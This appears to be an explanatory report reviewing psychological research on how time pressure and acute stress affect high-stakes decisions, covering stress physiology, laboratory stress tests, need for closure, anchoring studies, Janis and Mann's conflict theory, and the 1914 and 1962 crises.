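# Time Pressure, Acute Stress and the Quality of High-Stakes Decisions

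## What time pressure, stress and decision quality mean

Time pressure and stress can change how much information people look for when making a decision, how they compare the options, and whether they check their work before acting on it. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly in laboratories. Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, note that experiments on time pressure have mostly asked students to choose between hypothetical apartments or gambles. Researchers who study organizations have instead examined accidents, late engineering projects and political crises. The subject matters most for high-stakes decisions, in which a mistake has serious consequences and is hard to undo.

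Epel, Crosswell and colleagues (2018) point out in *More than a feeling* that researchers use the word "stress" both for things that happen to a person, such as losing a job, and for the person's reaction to them. They call the event a stressor and the reaction a stress response. A deadline is a stressor, and how strong a stress response it produces depends on the person and the task.

### Deadlines, time pressure, acute stress and chronic pressure

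Time pressure means having less time than the person would normally use for a decision, and knowing it. It is different from a deadline, which is a time by which someone has to decide. A manager who has until Friday to make a decision that takes her an hour has a deadline but is not under time pressure. If a patient is getting worse by the minute, the doctor is under a lot of time pressure even though nobody has set a deadline.

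People's sense of time pressure depends on both the time they need and the time they have. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, told participants how much time a task required and how much was available, then asked how pressed they would feel. They compared how well three formulas fitted the ratings: the ratio of the two times, the difference between them, and a relative difference, in which being an hour short matters more for a short task than for a long one. The relative difference fitted best.

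Felt time pressure can also vary when the time limit does not. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had 163 students draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks paid more per card but lost money overall, while the other two paid less but made money overall. DeDonno and Demaree told all the students that they had two seconds per card. They also told one group that this was usually enough time to learn the task, and the other that it usually was not. The reassured students took about 61 of their 100 cards from the profitable decks, and the others took about 55. This one sentence of instruction thus made a moderate difference, a little under half a standard deviation. Felt time pressure may not be the only cause, though, because telling people that they have too little time to succeed also tells them to expect failure, and DeDonno and Demaree report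 no measure of how hurried the students felt. They also varied the actual time allowed, but they found no significant effect, doubted that the manipulation had worked, and left those results out.

Acute stress is a bodily and mental response, lasting minutes to a few hours, to a demand or threat that seems hard to meet. In the definition psychologists use most often, which Epel and colleagues trace to Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, stress arises when a person perceives the demands of a situation as greater than their ability to deal with it. So a strong blitz chess player, with a few minutes for a whole game, can be under severe time pressure and enjoy it, while a patient with a frightening diagnosis and a month to choose a treatment can be acutely stressed without being short of time. In an earlier experiment that Maule and Summers describe, people working to a deadline felt both more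 anxious and more energetic than people without one. When Maule and Summers asked 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers, about a recent hurried decision, they found that people could experience time pressure as a hindrance or as a welcome challenge. Because the professionals were recalling and grading their own decisions, their answers are better evidence of how time pressure feels than of how it affects decisions.

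Chronic pressure consists of demands that last weeks to years, such as sustained competition, long hours and one deadline after another. Researchers have not agreed on how long stress must last to count as chronic. Epel and colleagues suggest six months, while an older scale they cite requires only four weeks. *Chronic stress in relation to clinical burnout*, a review of earlier reviews, finds that some researchers use "chronic stress" to mean lasting exposure to stressors, while others mean a stress response that persists. In this report, "chronic pressure" refers only to the exposure, because the response may or may not follow.

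Epel and colleagues classify a single deadline as a minor daily event, like rushing or an argument. The same kind of event becomes a chronic stressor when it keeps recurring. They followed about 180 mothers over 21 days, some of whom were caring for a child with autism, a standard example of a chronic stressor. The caregivers reported a moderate or major stressful event on 51% of days, against 42% for the other mothers. But even on days without such an event, the caregivers' evening stress ratings were about as high as the other mothers' ratings on days with one. Long-term pressure seems to have raised the caregivers' baseline stress, an effect that would not show up in a study of one stressful afternoon.

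### What the body does

The body responds to a threat along two routes. The faster one is through the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. Adrenaline and noradrenaline enter the blood, and heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate rise. The slower one is a relay of hormones called the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, or HPA axis. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, releases a hormone that prompts the pituitary gland to release another. This second hormone travels through the blood to the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, and prompts them to make cortisol. Cortisol frees stored energy and, as it builds up, slows the relay. According to *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress*, the adrenaline response takes effect within seconds and the cortisol response within minutes.

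Cortisol peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after stress begins, according to *Stress and decision making* by Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013); *Salivary alpha-amylase over cortisol ratio as a longitudinal indicator of work stress* gives 15 to 30 minutes. Someone who decides five minutes after hearing alarming news is therefore in a different chemical state from someone who decides after half an hour. To study the effect of this timing, Pabst and colleagues gave young men a gambling task 5, 18 or 28 minutes after a stressor began. The men tested at 5 minutes gambled more cautiously than rested men, while those tested at 28 minutes did not differ significantly from the rested men. Each group had only ten men, so the results justify taking timing seriously but little more.

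Researchers usually track the cortisol response in saliva. For the adrenaline response, they often measure alpha-amylase, an enzyme in saliva, though Pabst and colleagues concede that it is an imperfect marker. Neither measure works for pressure that lasts months. *Biomarkers of stress across biological systems* (Weiss, Elrefaay and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can then use hair, which stores cortisol as it grows. Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so a three-centimetre strand gives an average cortisol level for the past three months.

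These measures and people's own reports of stress are not interchangeable. An executive who feels calm, for example, may still have high cortisol. Epel and colleagues put the correlation between reported stress and nervous system activity at around 0.20, which means that each accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. Weiss and colleagues add that under prolonged stress the hormonal response can fade while the person still feels strained.

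### How laboratories make people stressed

The standard method of inducing stress in the laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, which Clemens Kirschbaum and colleagues published in 1993. In the version that Pabst and colleagues used, participants have five minutes to prepare for a mock job interview. They then speak for five minutes in front of a man and a woman in white coats, who stay neutral and distant, and count backwards in steps of 17 for another five minutes. A video camera records them throughout. The test takes about 18 minutes, including instructions.

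The Trier test causes stress because participants are being judged and have little control over the situation. *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses* (Dickerson and Kemeny, 2004) pooled 208 laboratory studies and found that psychological stressors generally raised cortisol, but by very different amounts. Among tasks that people were trying to do well, the ones that raised it were those in which others could judge the performance badly or the person had no control. *Inducing stress, experiencing stress* (Wesarg-Menzel and Engert, 2026) collected accounts from 46 researchers who use the Trier test. Several reported that almost all of their participants showed some distress, and in a small number of cases participants cried or fainted. One researcher found that the test had almost no effect on military veterans, some of whom enjoyed it. This is an anecdote, but it fits the definition of stress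 as depending on how people perceive the demands on them and their means of meeting those demands.

In the cold pressor test, a cruder method, the participant holds a hand in ice water for up to about three minutes. Schwabe, Haddad and Schachinger (2008), in *HPA axis activation by a socially evaluated cold-pressor test*, observe that this strongly activates the sympathetic nervous system but raises cortisol only moderately or little, and they tested a version that adds social evaluation. *Intra-individual psychological and physiological responses to acute laboratory stressors of different intensity* reports a comparison of four stressors in the same people, in which the Trier test produced the largest cortisol response and hard exercise on a stationary bicycle produced the largest response in heart rate and related measures. The choice of method therefore determines whether an experiment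 mostly examines the sympathetic response or the cortisol response.

In a third method, threat of shock, the experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant and warns that a mild electric shock may come at any moment while a certain signal is showing. Few shocks are needed, because the waiting causes the stress. The experimenter can switch the threat on and off within a session and so compare the same person with and without it.

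None of the three methods leaves participants short of time to decide. Wesarg-Menzel and Engert report that participants in the Trier test commonly run out of things to say before their five minutes are up. A stress experiment is therefore not necessarily evidence about deadlines, and participants in a deadline experiment may not be under much stress.

### What counts as a good decision

Whether pressure harms decisions depends on which of four measures of decision quality researchers use. They can judge the process by recording what a person looked up, which options she compared and whether she looked for reasons against the one she favoured. They can judge consistency by posing the same problem twice, or in two wordings, and checking whether the answer changes. They can judge accuracy by comparing the choice with a known standard, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the true odds of a bet.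 Or they can judge what happened afterwards, the outcome.

Measures of decision quality can disagree. A person can be consistently wrong, and a thorough search can end in a mistake. Maule and Summers cite research in which time pressure made people more consistent, in that they were less sensitive to trivial changes of wording, and other research in which it lowered the value of what they chose. A claim that time pressure improves or ruins decisions therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

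Most people judge a decision by its outcome, but for a single decision the outcome is the least reliable measure of quality. The gambling task that Pabst and colleagues used shows why. The player bets on 18 throws of a die, and each bet can cover one, two, three or four of the six numbers. The computer displays the rules and the stakes throughout. The last column below is calculated from the odds.

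| Numbers covered | Chance of winning | Amount won or lost | Average result per throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | €1,000 | −€667 |
| 2 | 2 in 6 | €500 | −€167 |
| 3 | 3 in 6 | €200 | €0 |
| 4 | 4 in 6 | €100 | +€33 |

Pabst and colleagues scored choices instead of winnings, because winnings depend partly on luck. Covering four numbers is the best bet but loses one throw in three, while covering one number is a very poor bet that wins one throw in six and then pays ten times as much. The score was the number of bets on three or four numbers minus the number of bets on one or two.

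Luck matters less when a choice is repeated. A player who covers four numbers on all 18 throws has only about a 4% chance of finishing with less money than he started with. But a government deciding whether to evacuate a city makes that choice once. People tend to call the evacuation foolish if nothing happens, just as they call a reckless decision bold if it succeeds. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. It matters for decisions made under deadlines because skipping a check usually does no visible harm, so the decision to skip it can look sound.

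### Trading accuracy for speed

More time usually buys more evidence, and more evidence usually makes a choice more accurate. Psychologists call the resulting exchange the speed-accuracy trade-off. Suppose someone has to answer a yes-or-no question, and each piece of evidence, or signal, points to the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others. She follows the majority. With one signal she is right 60% of the time. With five, she is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

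10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

That is about 68%. With 25 signals, the same kind of sum gives 84.6%. Cutting the number of signals she has time for from 25 to five therefore lowers her accuracy by about 16 percentage points, although she is no more careless with each signal than before.

Deciding after five signals is still better than waiting for 25 if the wait for each further signal loses more than about 0.8% of the value of a right answer, because a patient is bleeding or a rival is about to close the deal. Going from one signal to five raises the chance of a right answer by about two percentage points per added signal, but going from five to 25 raises it by only 0.8 points per added signal. Someone who plans on five can also stop after three if all three agree, since the last two cannot overturn the majority.

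This depends on the pieces of evidence being independent. If a rumour has a 60% chance of being right, hearing it twenty-five times leaves that chance at 60%. Extra time helps only if people use it to gather evidence that could have come out differently, so a team that uses an extra week to reread the same report gains very little.

A loss of accuracy under a deadline does not by itself show that anyone's judgment has failed, and researchers disagree about what other effects pressure has. Some think it degrades judgment itself, so that hurried or frightened people make poor use of even the time they have. Others think people adapt by focusing on the most important information, and lose little of value. A third group thinks the main damage comes from what organizations do to meet a deadline, such as dropping tests and reviews, regardless of the state of mind of the people involved.

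The disagreement matters for AI because developers compete to release new models, and each release depends on people to run safety tests, interpret the results and approve the model, often by a deadline. If pressure impairs their judgment, rest and more time may solve the problem, but if the company has cut the tests, even a calm reviewer will lack the results needed to assess the model.

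## The case that pressure narrows attention and ends the search too early

If pressure damages judgment itself, people under pressure should overlook information they had time to use, or settle on an answer before they have to. Psychologists who think this happens offer two main explanations: arousal narrows attention, and pressure makes people so keen to have an answer that they stop looking for a better one.

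### How arousal narrows attention

Easterbrook (1959), in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*, proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that people and animals use. A cue is any information that can guide behaviour. For a driver, the cues include the car in front, the speedometer and a cyclist at the edge of her vision. If Easterbrook is right, a frightened driver stops using the least relevant cues first.

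Easterbrook drew on about 60 earlier studies rather than a new experiment. Their subjects ranged from hungry rats to copy typists, and arousal had sometimes improved performance and sometimes damaged it. He proposed that the effect depends on which cues the task requires. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for ten available cues, ranked by relevance. A simple task requires the top three cues and a complex task requires the top seven. For each task, the remaining cues are distractions.

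| Cues the person uses | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (calm) | 7 distractions | 3 distractions |
| 7 | 4 distractions | No distractions, nothing missing |
| 5 | 2 distractions | 2 needed cues missing |
| 2 (very aroused) | 1 needed cue missing | 5 needed cues missing |

A little arousal helps people with both simple and complex tasks because it removes distractions. With more arousal, they continue to improve on simple tasks but start to miss information they need for complex ones. Most high-stakes decisions are complex in this sense. For example, a doctor may reach the right diagnosis only by connecting the symptom everyone is watching with a drug mentioned on the third page of the notes.

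To test this hypothesis fairly, researchers have to decide which cues are central before they see the results. Otherwise they can make either result fit, by saying that the lost cues were distractions if performance improves and that they were needed if it gets worse. In some of the experiments Easterbrook reviewed, researchers did this by giving people a main task, such as tracking a target, and a side task, such as watching for signals elsewhere. Under high arousal, people did better on the main task and worse on the side task.

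Arousal could harm decisions in other ways. Leon and Revelle (1985), in *Effects of Anxiety on Analogical Reasoning*, compare Easterbrook's theory with two rivals. One is that anxious people pay attention to their worries instead of the task. The other is that worry takes up working memory, the limited store for information people are reasoning with. Maule and Summers add that people under time pressure have to keep track of the time, which also takes mental effort. All of these explanations predict that pressure makes hard tasks harder. Easterbrook's theory also gives a reason why pressure could make some tasks easier, so improvements under stress are useful evidence for it.

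Some studies have found improvements of this kind. People searched a display for a target more efficiently, and missed fewer targets, when they were under threat of an unpredictable electric shock than when they were not. *Can certain types of decision making be enhanced by stress?* describes an experiment in which police officers went through a stressful situation and then had to decide quickly, in a computer simulation, whether to shoot armed and unarmed men. Officers whose cortisol rose more made fewer errors, particularly when the man was black and armed. That fits Easterbrook if the weapon is the central cue. But the experiment did not control whose cortisol rose more, so those officers may have differed from the others in other ways. Some of the improvement could also reflect a greater readiness to shoot black men, since the only possible error with an armed man is not shooting him.

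How close the danger is may also matter. *Modality-Specific Attention Under Imminent But Not Remote Threat of Shock* tested 27 people during short periods in which a shock was imminent and fairly predictable, and long periods in which it was not. It used the startle reflex to measure attention, and found that people concentrated on one of their senses only when the shock was imminent. The study is small, but it is a reason to doubt that someone with a deadline next month has the same narrow attention as someone about to be hurt.

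### Choosing before seeing every option

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress also damages the search for a good option. He had 101 undergraduates, 59 women and 42 men, solve decision problems on a computer. He threatened some with electric shocks they could control and others with shocks they could not, and left the rest unstressed. He tracked how the students went through the alternatives to look for three failures: choosing before seeing every alternative, scanning the alternatives in no particular order, and spending too little time on each.

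The stressed students were significantly more likely than the others to choose too early and to scan the options unsystematically. Keinan claims significant effects for only those two failures in the summary of the results. Whether the students could control the threat made no difference to their performance.

Keinan set no time limit, yet the stressed students chose without looking at every alternative. Their scanning resembles hypervigilance, the hurried, disordered search of someone who believes time is running out.

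However, the students may have hurried because they expected a shock and wanted to finish and leave, which would have been sensible when little depended on their answers. Keinan also found that students' scanning patterns correlated with how many problems they got right. This suggests that bad scanning leads to wrong answers, but in weaker students both might have the same cause.

### Which evidence hurried people keep

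Maule and Summers describe a 1974 experiment in which Wright found that people under time pressure concentrated on negative information and neglected positive information. This can change what people choose. Suppose one flat is large, cheap and close to work but on a noisy street, while another is ordinary in every respect. Someone who weighs everything may well take the first flat, while someone who mainly looks for faults will take the second. Looking for faults is faster, because one serious fault can rule an option out, whereas showing that an option is the best takes several good points.

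Other researchers replicated Wright's result several times, but in 1990 Svenson, Edland and Slovic found that hurried participants favoured positive information rather than negative. Maule and Summers think that people in each study kept the more important information and dropped the rest, and that the studies differed in whether the important information was positive or negative. If so, Wright's result is weak evidence that time pressure damages judgment, because his participants may have been selecting information sensibly.

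Stress without a deadline seems to make people favour good news. In experiments reviewed by Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall, people who had held a hand in ice water or given a speech paid more attention to positive information and discounted negative information (summarised by the Association for Psychological Science, 2012). They also learned better from positive feedback and worse from negative feedback. A person who is both stressed and hurried could therefore lean either way, and Wright's experiment does not show that pressure generally makes people cautious.

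### Seizing and freezing

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski explains early decisions through the need for cognitive closure, which is the wish for any definite answer instead of continued uncertainty. Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, gives the example of a school leaver's exam score. A college admissions officer has a general need for closure and wants to know the score, whatever it is. The student's mother wants to hear that it is high. Kruglanski calls her wish a need for a specific closure, and it biases her towards good news.

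A deadline increases the need for closure because people have to reach an answer before they can act. Kruglanski expects noise, fatigue, alcohol and dull work to increase it too, because thinking is unpleasant in those conditions and having an answer lets people stop.

*Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes two tendencies that follow from the need for closure. People who need closure want an answer as soon as possible, so they seize on early information that promises one. They then want to keep that answer for as long as possible, so they freeze on it and resist later evidence. A manager may therefore be unusually open to suggestions before she has made up her mind and unusually closed to them afterward, which gives whoever reaches her first an advantage regardless of the quality of their argument.

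People who freeze on a judgment may sincerely feel certain of it. Kruglanski reports that time pressure, noise and dull tasks all made people more confident in their judgments, often while they considered less information. He thinks they were confident because they had thought of few alternatives, and so had little reason to doubt the one they chose. This makes it hard for people to correct early closure themselves, since a hurried person who feels sure will not ask for more time.

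Need for closure also affects what information people look for. In a 1988 study that Kruglanski describes, he and Ofra Mayseless asked people to work out whether someone belonged to a certain profession. People with a high need for closure tended to look for features typical of the profession, while people who wanted to avoid closure looked for information that would distinguish it from other possibilities. Suppose the question is whether a woman is an architect or a painter. Creativity is equally typical of both, so learning that she is creative doesn't help tell which she is, but learning that she is good at mathematics would. People under pressure can thus collect plenty of information that fits their first guess but also fits the alternative.

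### First impressions, anchors and stereotypes

Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, tested the idea in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 trainee teachers. They varied the time pressure on participants and how much reason they had to fear having their judgments evaluated.

In one experiment, time pressure strengthened the primacy effect, the tendency to give early information about a person more weight than later information. For example, someone who hears that a job candidate is inventive and hardworking, and then that he is unreliable and quarrelsome, tends to like him better than someone who hears the same facts in reverse order. The effect was weaker when participants expected to answer for their judgments.

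Another experiment concerned anchoring, in which people start from a number and do not move far enough away from it. Participants had to choose the likelier of two events. Suppose the choice is between one draw with a 50% chance of winning and seven draws with a 90% chance each, all of which have to win. People start from 90% and adjust downwards, but too little. The chance of winning all seven draws is

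0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478

so the single draw is the better bet. People make the opposite mistake if they have seven draws with only a 10% chance each and need to win just once. They start from 10% and do not adjust far enough upwards, although the true chance is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.522

People tend to overestimate the chance that all of several events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Kruglanski and Freund found that time pressure generally made both mistakes larger and accountability made them smaller. Many plans work only if every step succeeds, and many systems fail if any one of several small faults occurs, so people who make these mistakes will think such plans and systems are safer than they are.

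Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would increase ethnic stereotyping and that fear of evaluation would reduce it. Their participants were of Ashkenazi or Sephardi origin, the two main Jewish groups in Israel. Kruglanski and Webster later listed stereotyping among the effects of need for closure for which they saw evidence.

The two researchers also expected time pressure to have more effect on people who feared evaluation than on those who did not. This makes sense if people with no reason to fear a mistake are careless even when they have plenty of time. But the prediction also implies that accountability does less good when time is short, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use it to counter haste.

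Time pressure may strengthen first impressions by increasing the wish for closure, or simply by leaving people less time to absorb what comes later. Experiments without a deadline help to separate these explanations. *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy* (Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen, 1985) reports three experiments, two of which increased the need for a clear answer by asking for one overall judgment of a person instead of several separate ones. This increased the primacy effect without shortening the time. Kruglanski also reports a stronger primacy effect among mentally tired people. Tired people may also absorb less, but that explanation applies less well to the effect of asking for an overall judgment.

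### Later tests of the theory

Freund and colleagues described their three experiments as replications of the 1983 result on first impressions, and all three strongly confirmed their hypotheses. In a later experiment, 58 people predicted whether a job candidate would succeed. They relied more on early information under high time pressure, and introverts did so more than extraverts. However, Kruglanski co-wrote all of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same results would be from research groups with no stake in the theory.

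An independent group has cast doubt on the claim about anchoring. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four experiments with 898 people in total to test whether people with less time stay closer to an anchor. None showed an effect of time. The group preregistered all four experiments, publishing its plans before collecting the data so that it could not quietly choose the analysis that gave the best result.

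In their first experiment, Röseler and colleagues asked 180 people with a median age of 55 to estimate the lengths of rivers. Each question came with an anchor, a hint that the river was longer than a low number or shorter than a high one. Estimates were on average about 1,570 kilometres longer after a high anchor than after a low one. Some participants had two minutes for 30 rivers, and the others had as long as they liked. The limited group spent a median of about two minutes, against almost four and a half for the others, but the anchors did not influence them significantly more.

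This is a serious failure for the theory, but the evidence has gaps. The participants with two minutes did not report hurrying noticeably more than the others, so although they had less time, they may not have known it was too little. In two of the other experiments, the anchors had an inconsistent effect or none, which left little for time pressure to strengthen. The fourth experiment used standard anchoring questions with a time limit on each. The anchors worked, but the time limit still made no difference.

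Röseler and colleagues also list earlier tests by other researchers, which had mixed results. None was preregistered, and one positive result depended on an anchoring effect that later failed to replicate. The list does not include Kruglanski and Freund's experiment, which used a different kind of task, working out a probability from a starting number. A time limit can interrupt a calculation, but someone guessing the length of an unfamiliar river may have nothing to calculate, however long she has. People solving equations do seem to rely more on an anchor when hurried. So time pressure may strengthen anchoring when people have to calculate, but there is now little reason to think it does so in general.

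Some research on groups also goes against the theory. *Effects of Time Pressure and Informational Access on Hidden Profile Solution* (Bowman, 2002) reports that Kelly and Karau unexpectedly found in 1999 that groups in a hurry solved a "hidden profile" problem better than groups with ample time. In such a problem, each member knows different facts, and the best option becomes clear only when the group combines them. A group that settles on the first plausible option should therefore do badly.

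### Students, stakes and personality

Most of this evidence comes from students. Kruglanski and Freund's three experiments had 344 participants in total, or about 115 per experiment, before any division into groups with more or less time and more or less fear of evaluation. Small groups make it easier to miss a real effect, and when journals prefer positive results, published effects tend to look larger than they are. It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to professionals. Pietsch and Messier (2017) reviewed research on how people in accounting revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and found no accounting studies of how the order of information affects people under different levels of time pressure, even though auditors can face filing deadlines.

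Participants also had little to lose, which could have distorted the results in either direction. Freund and colleagues found a weaker primacy effect when a mistake could harm the person being judged. A surgeon or a minister has much more reason than a student to fear a mistake, and so might freeze less than the laboratory results suggest. But high stakes also increase arousal, and if Easterbrook is right, very strong arousal makes people use too few cues for a complex decision. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger because their stakes were trivial.

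Need for closure is a lasting trait as well as a passing state. Some people prefer quick, definite answers even when nobody is hurrying them, and in 1994 Webster and Kruglanski published a questionnaire to measure this. Several of the best-known findings come from the questionnaire. In 1998, for example, Houghton and Kardes asked people to estimate the market shares of several companies, then told them that one company was changing its strategy, for instance by spending more on research. Market shares add up to 100%, so if one company gains five points, its competitors must lose five between them. People who scored high on need for closure were more likely to revise the share of the company they had just heard about without adjusting the others to match.

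This result shows how people with a certain personality tend to reason. It does not show that a deadline makes everyone reason that way, because high scorers may differ from low scorers in other respects. Neuberg and colleagues also criticized the questionnaire itself in 1997, and Kruglanski and colleagues replied the same year in "Psychological theory testing versus psychometric nay-saying". To learn what deadlines do, researchers have to impose them on some people, chosen at random, and not on others. Kruglanski and Freund did this, and so did Röseler and colleagues, but their results on anchoring differed.

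## Conflict theory: vigilance, panic and avoidance in crisis decisions

Conflict theory, developed by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, draws on research into how people respond to warnings of serious illness, floods, tornadoes and air raids. These people had far more to lose than the students in the closure experiments. In *Decision Making* (1977), Janis and Mann argued that an important choice is itself a source of stress, because the person both wants to take a course of action and wants to avoid it. They called this decisional conflict.

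Janis and Mann thought people make the best decisions when they are worried enough to search for a better option and still expect to find one. They expected people who felt almost no stress to decide badly, because nothing prompts them to look into the matter.

### Four questions and five patterns

Janis and Mann described a decision as a series of four questions, which a person may answer without putting them into words. The questions arise when a threat or an opportunity makes her doubt what she is doing. A "no" leads to one of the patterns in the table, while a "yes" or a "maybe" takes her to the next question.

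| Question | Pattern if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is it risky not to change? | Unconflicted adherence: she carries on as before |
| Is it risky to change? | Unconflicted change: she takes the obvious new course without examining others |
| Is there hope of a better option? | Defensive avoidance: she looks for a way to escape the choice |
| Is there time to find it? | Hypervigilance: she searches in a panic and grabs the first apparent way out |

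Someone who answers all four questions without a "no" is in the fifth pattern, vigilance. She searches thoroughly and weighs the options without bias before she chooses. (Outside conflict theory, "hypervigilance" often just means being constantly on the alert for danger.)

A person in defensive avoidance may put the decision off, pass it to someone else, or rationalize. Rationalizing, which Janis and Mann called "bolstering," means picking the least bad option, then exaggerating its advantages and playing down its drawbacks until it seems good. George (1986) writes in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* that people may turn to bolstering when a strict deadline rules out delay. He warns that someone who wants the discomfort to end may also choose earlier than she has to, and so lose time she could have spent getting advice; her colleagues may see the early choice as decisive.

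Suppose the head of a town's water company learns that a sample from the main reservoir contained dangerous bacteria. She thinks that leaving the water on could make people ill, and that turning it off would leave the hospital and the fire brigade without a supply. She hopes to find a better option than either, and she has time to look because the suspect water will not reach any homes until tomorrow morning. All four of Janis and Mann's conditions for vigilance are met, so they would expect her to be vigilant. She orders a second test, asks her engineers whether they can isolate the reservoir, and finds out how much water the hospital needs and how many tankers she can hire.

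If only the time changes, so that the water will reach the first homes in 20 minutes, she still believes that a better option exists but does not expect to find it before then. Janis and Mann would now expect hypervigilance, in which she orders a shutdown, cancels it, orders it again, and finally does whatever the last caller suggested. Anyone would have to act quickly here, so her mistake is wasting the 20 minutes rather than hurrying.

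In the next case, she again has until the morning, but she has lost hope because she believes that there are no tankers and that nobody can isolate the reservoir. She may wait for another test that she doesn't need, ask the health department to decide, or remind herself that the laboratory has been wrong before. More time could keep her from panicking, but it does little to help once she has lost hope, because she doesn't use it.

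In the two remaining cases she is calm. If she believes that a second reservoir is full of clean water and that switching to it is safe, she switches without asking when anyone last inspected the pipes. If she believes that the sample bottle was dirty, she does nothing. Janis and Mann counted both patterns as defective. But if the bottle really was dirty, doing nothing was correct and a long search would have wasted effort. The four questions concern the person's beliefs, and whether a quick answer is a mistake depends partly on whether they are true.

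### Seven criteria of a good process

Janis and Mann judged decisions by their process. They listed seven things that a vigilant person does, as far as her abilities allow:

1. She looks at a wide range of options.
2. She considers all the goals and values that the choice affects.
3. She weighs what she knows about the costs, risks and benefits of each option.
4. She searches hard for new information about the options.
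5. She takes in new information and expert advice correctly, even when it counts against the option she first preferred.
6. She goes over all the options again before choosing, including those she had rejected.
7. She plans in detail how to carry out the choice, and what to do if the known risks materialize.

Vigilance is a matter of degree, and Janis and Mann suggested scoring each criterion from zero to ten. They also devised the decisional balance sheet, a worksheet for weighing options. They claimed that people who meet the criteria are more likely to reach their goals, stick to their decisions and feel satisfied with them.

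### Does stress produce the patterns?

In conflict theory, stress affects how people make decisions, which in turn affects the outcomes. Testing the effect of stress requires measuring it separately from the quality of the decision, which few researchers have done.

Janis and Mann conceded that nobody had yet run an experiment designed to settle whether their theory was right. In a 1969 experiment by Mann, Janis and a colleague, students had to choose between an unpleasant taste and a loud noise. Their heart rates were highest when they announced their choice, and fell when they learned they would not have to go through with it. Janis and Mann concluded that having to decide is stressful. In a master's thesis on conflict theory, *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, Tait (1986) objects that the students may simply have dreaded the noise or the taste.

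Tait found only one earlier attempt to test the theory itself. In 1982 Perry, Lindell and Green reported interviews with 230 people living at three distances from Mount St. Helens, a volcano in the north-western United States that was threatening to erupt. They expected those who lived nearest to see the most danger and to respond differently from the rest, but people at all three distances saw about the same danger. Perry and colleagues still claimed support for the theory, because everyone seemed to see a high risk and to be seeking information. Tait rightly rejects this conclusion, because without a calmer group for comparison the study could not show what difference worry makes.

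For her own test, Tait sent questionnaires to executives at about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan. Of the 438 who replied, 263 worked for companies that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. She asked how stressful the decision had been and measured in four ways how vigilantly the executives had made it. If Janis and Mann were right, vigilance should have been highest at moderate stress. Only the number of alternatives considered followed that pattern, and that result fell short of statistical significance. Two of the other measures rose steadily with stress, and one had no relation to it. Moderate stress was not associated with better results on any of Tait's measures of decision quality, which included the executives' satisfaction and how well their choices matched their own ratings of the sites.

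The two rising measures fit half of the theory, since Janis and Mann expected people to become more careful as stress rose from low to moderate. An experiment by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach, which Tait also describes, supports this half too: people chose more analytical methods when they expected to defend their answers. There is much weaker evidence from executives for the other half, that high stress ruins decisions. Perhaps few executives choosing a factory site are stressed enough to panic. The reviewer Ramon Aldag raised this possibility in 1980, noting that most of Janis and Mann's solid evidence came from situations such as major surgery and escape from fire, which are far more stressful than ordinary management. Tait's executives were also recalling decisions made up to several years earlier, and searching harder may have given some of them more to worry about.

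George points out that the level of stress at which performance starts to fall differs between people, between tasks, and even from day to day for the same person doing the same task. A researcher can therefore explain a good decision in a crisis by saying that the stress was moderate, and a bad one by saying that it was extreme. George finds this problem in a series of detailed case studies of international crises, in which the quality of decisions often held up or improved. The investigators had no direct measure of how stressed each leader was, so they could not easily tell moderate from acute stress.

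Keinan's experiment with electric shocks avoids this problem because he controlled which students faced the threat. But he found hurried search even without a time limit, which suggests that a shortage of time is not the only cause of hypervigilance.

### 1914 and 1962

Political scientists have looked for the same effects in government records. In 1965, Holsti published a study of the messages that European leaders exchanged in the summer of 1914, before the First World War. He used content analysis, which sorts and counts statements in documents by fixed rules, to study how rising stress affected the leaders' sense of time, the flow of messages between them, and the options they saw for themselves, their allies and their enemies.

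George quotes Holsti's later summary of his findings. As stress rose, the number of messages grew enormously, and leaders often ignored or rejected information that did not fit what they expected or preferred. They worried more about time and concentrated on immediate consequences. They also came to believe that they and their allies had few options left while their enemies were still free to choose. Holsti thought this belief made them feel less responsible for what they did. If every government believes that only the other side can prevent a war, none has much reason to try. In Janis and Mann's terms, this is closer to shifting responsibility than to panic.

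Holsti compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which did not end in war. President Kennedy and his advisers secretly discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for six days before announcing their response. They considered air strikes and an invasion but chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leaders time to turn their ships back.

The comparison fits conflict theory, because Kennedy's group had time to search and used it, while the leaders of 1914 increasingly felt that they had none. But the crises differed in many other ways. Nuclear weapons gave both sides in 1962 a strong reason for caution, whereas the governments of 1914 had alliances to honour and armies that took days to mobilize. Two cases cannot show how much of the difference came from stress or from shortage of time.

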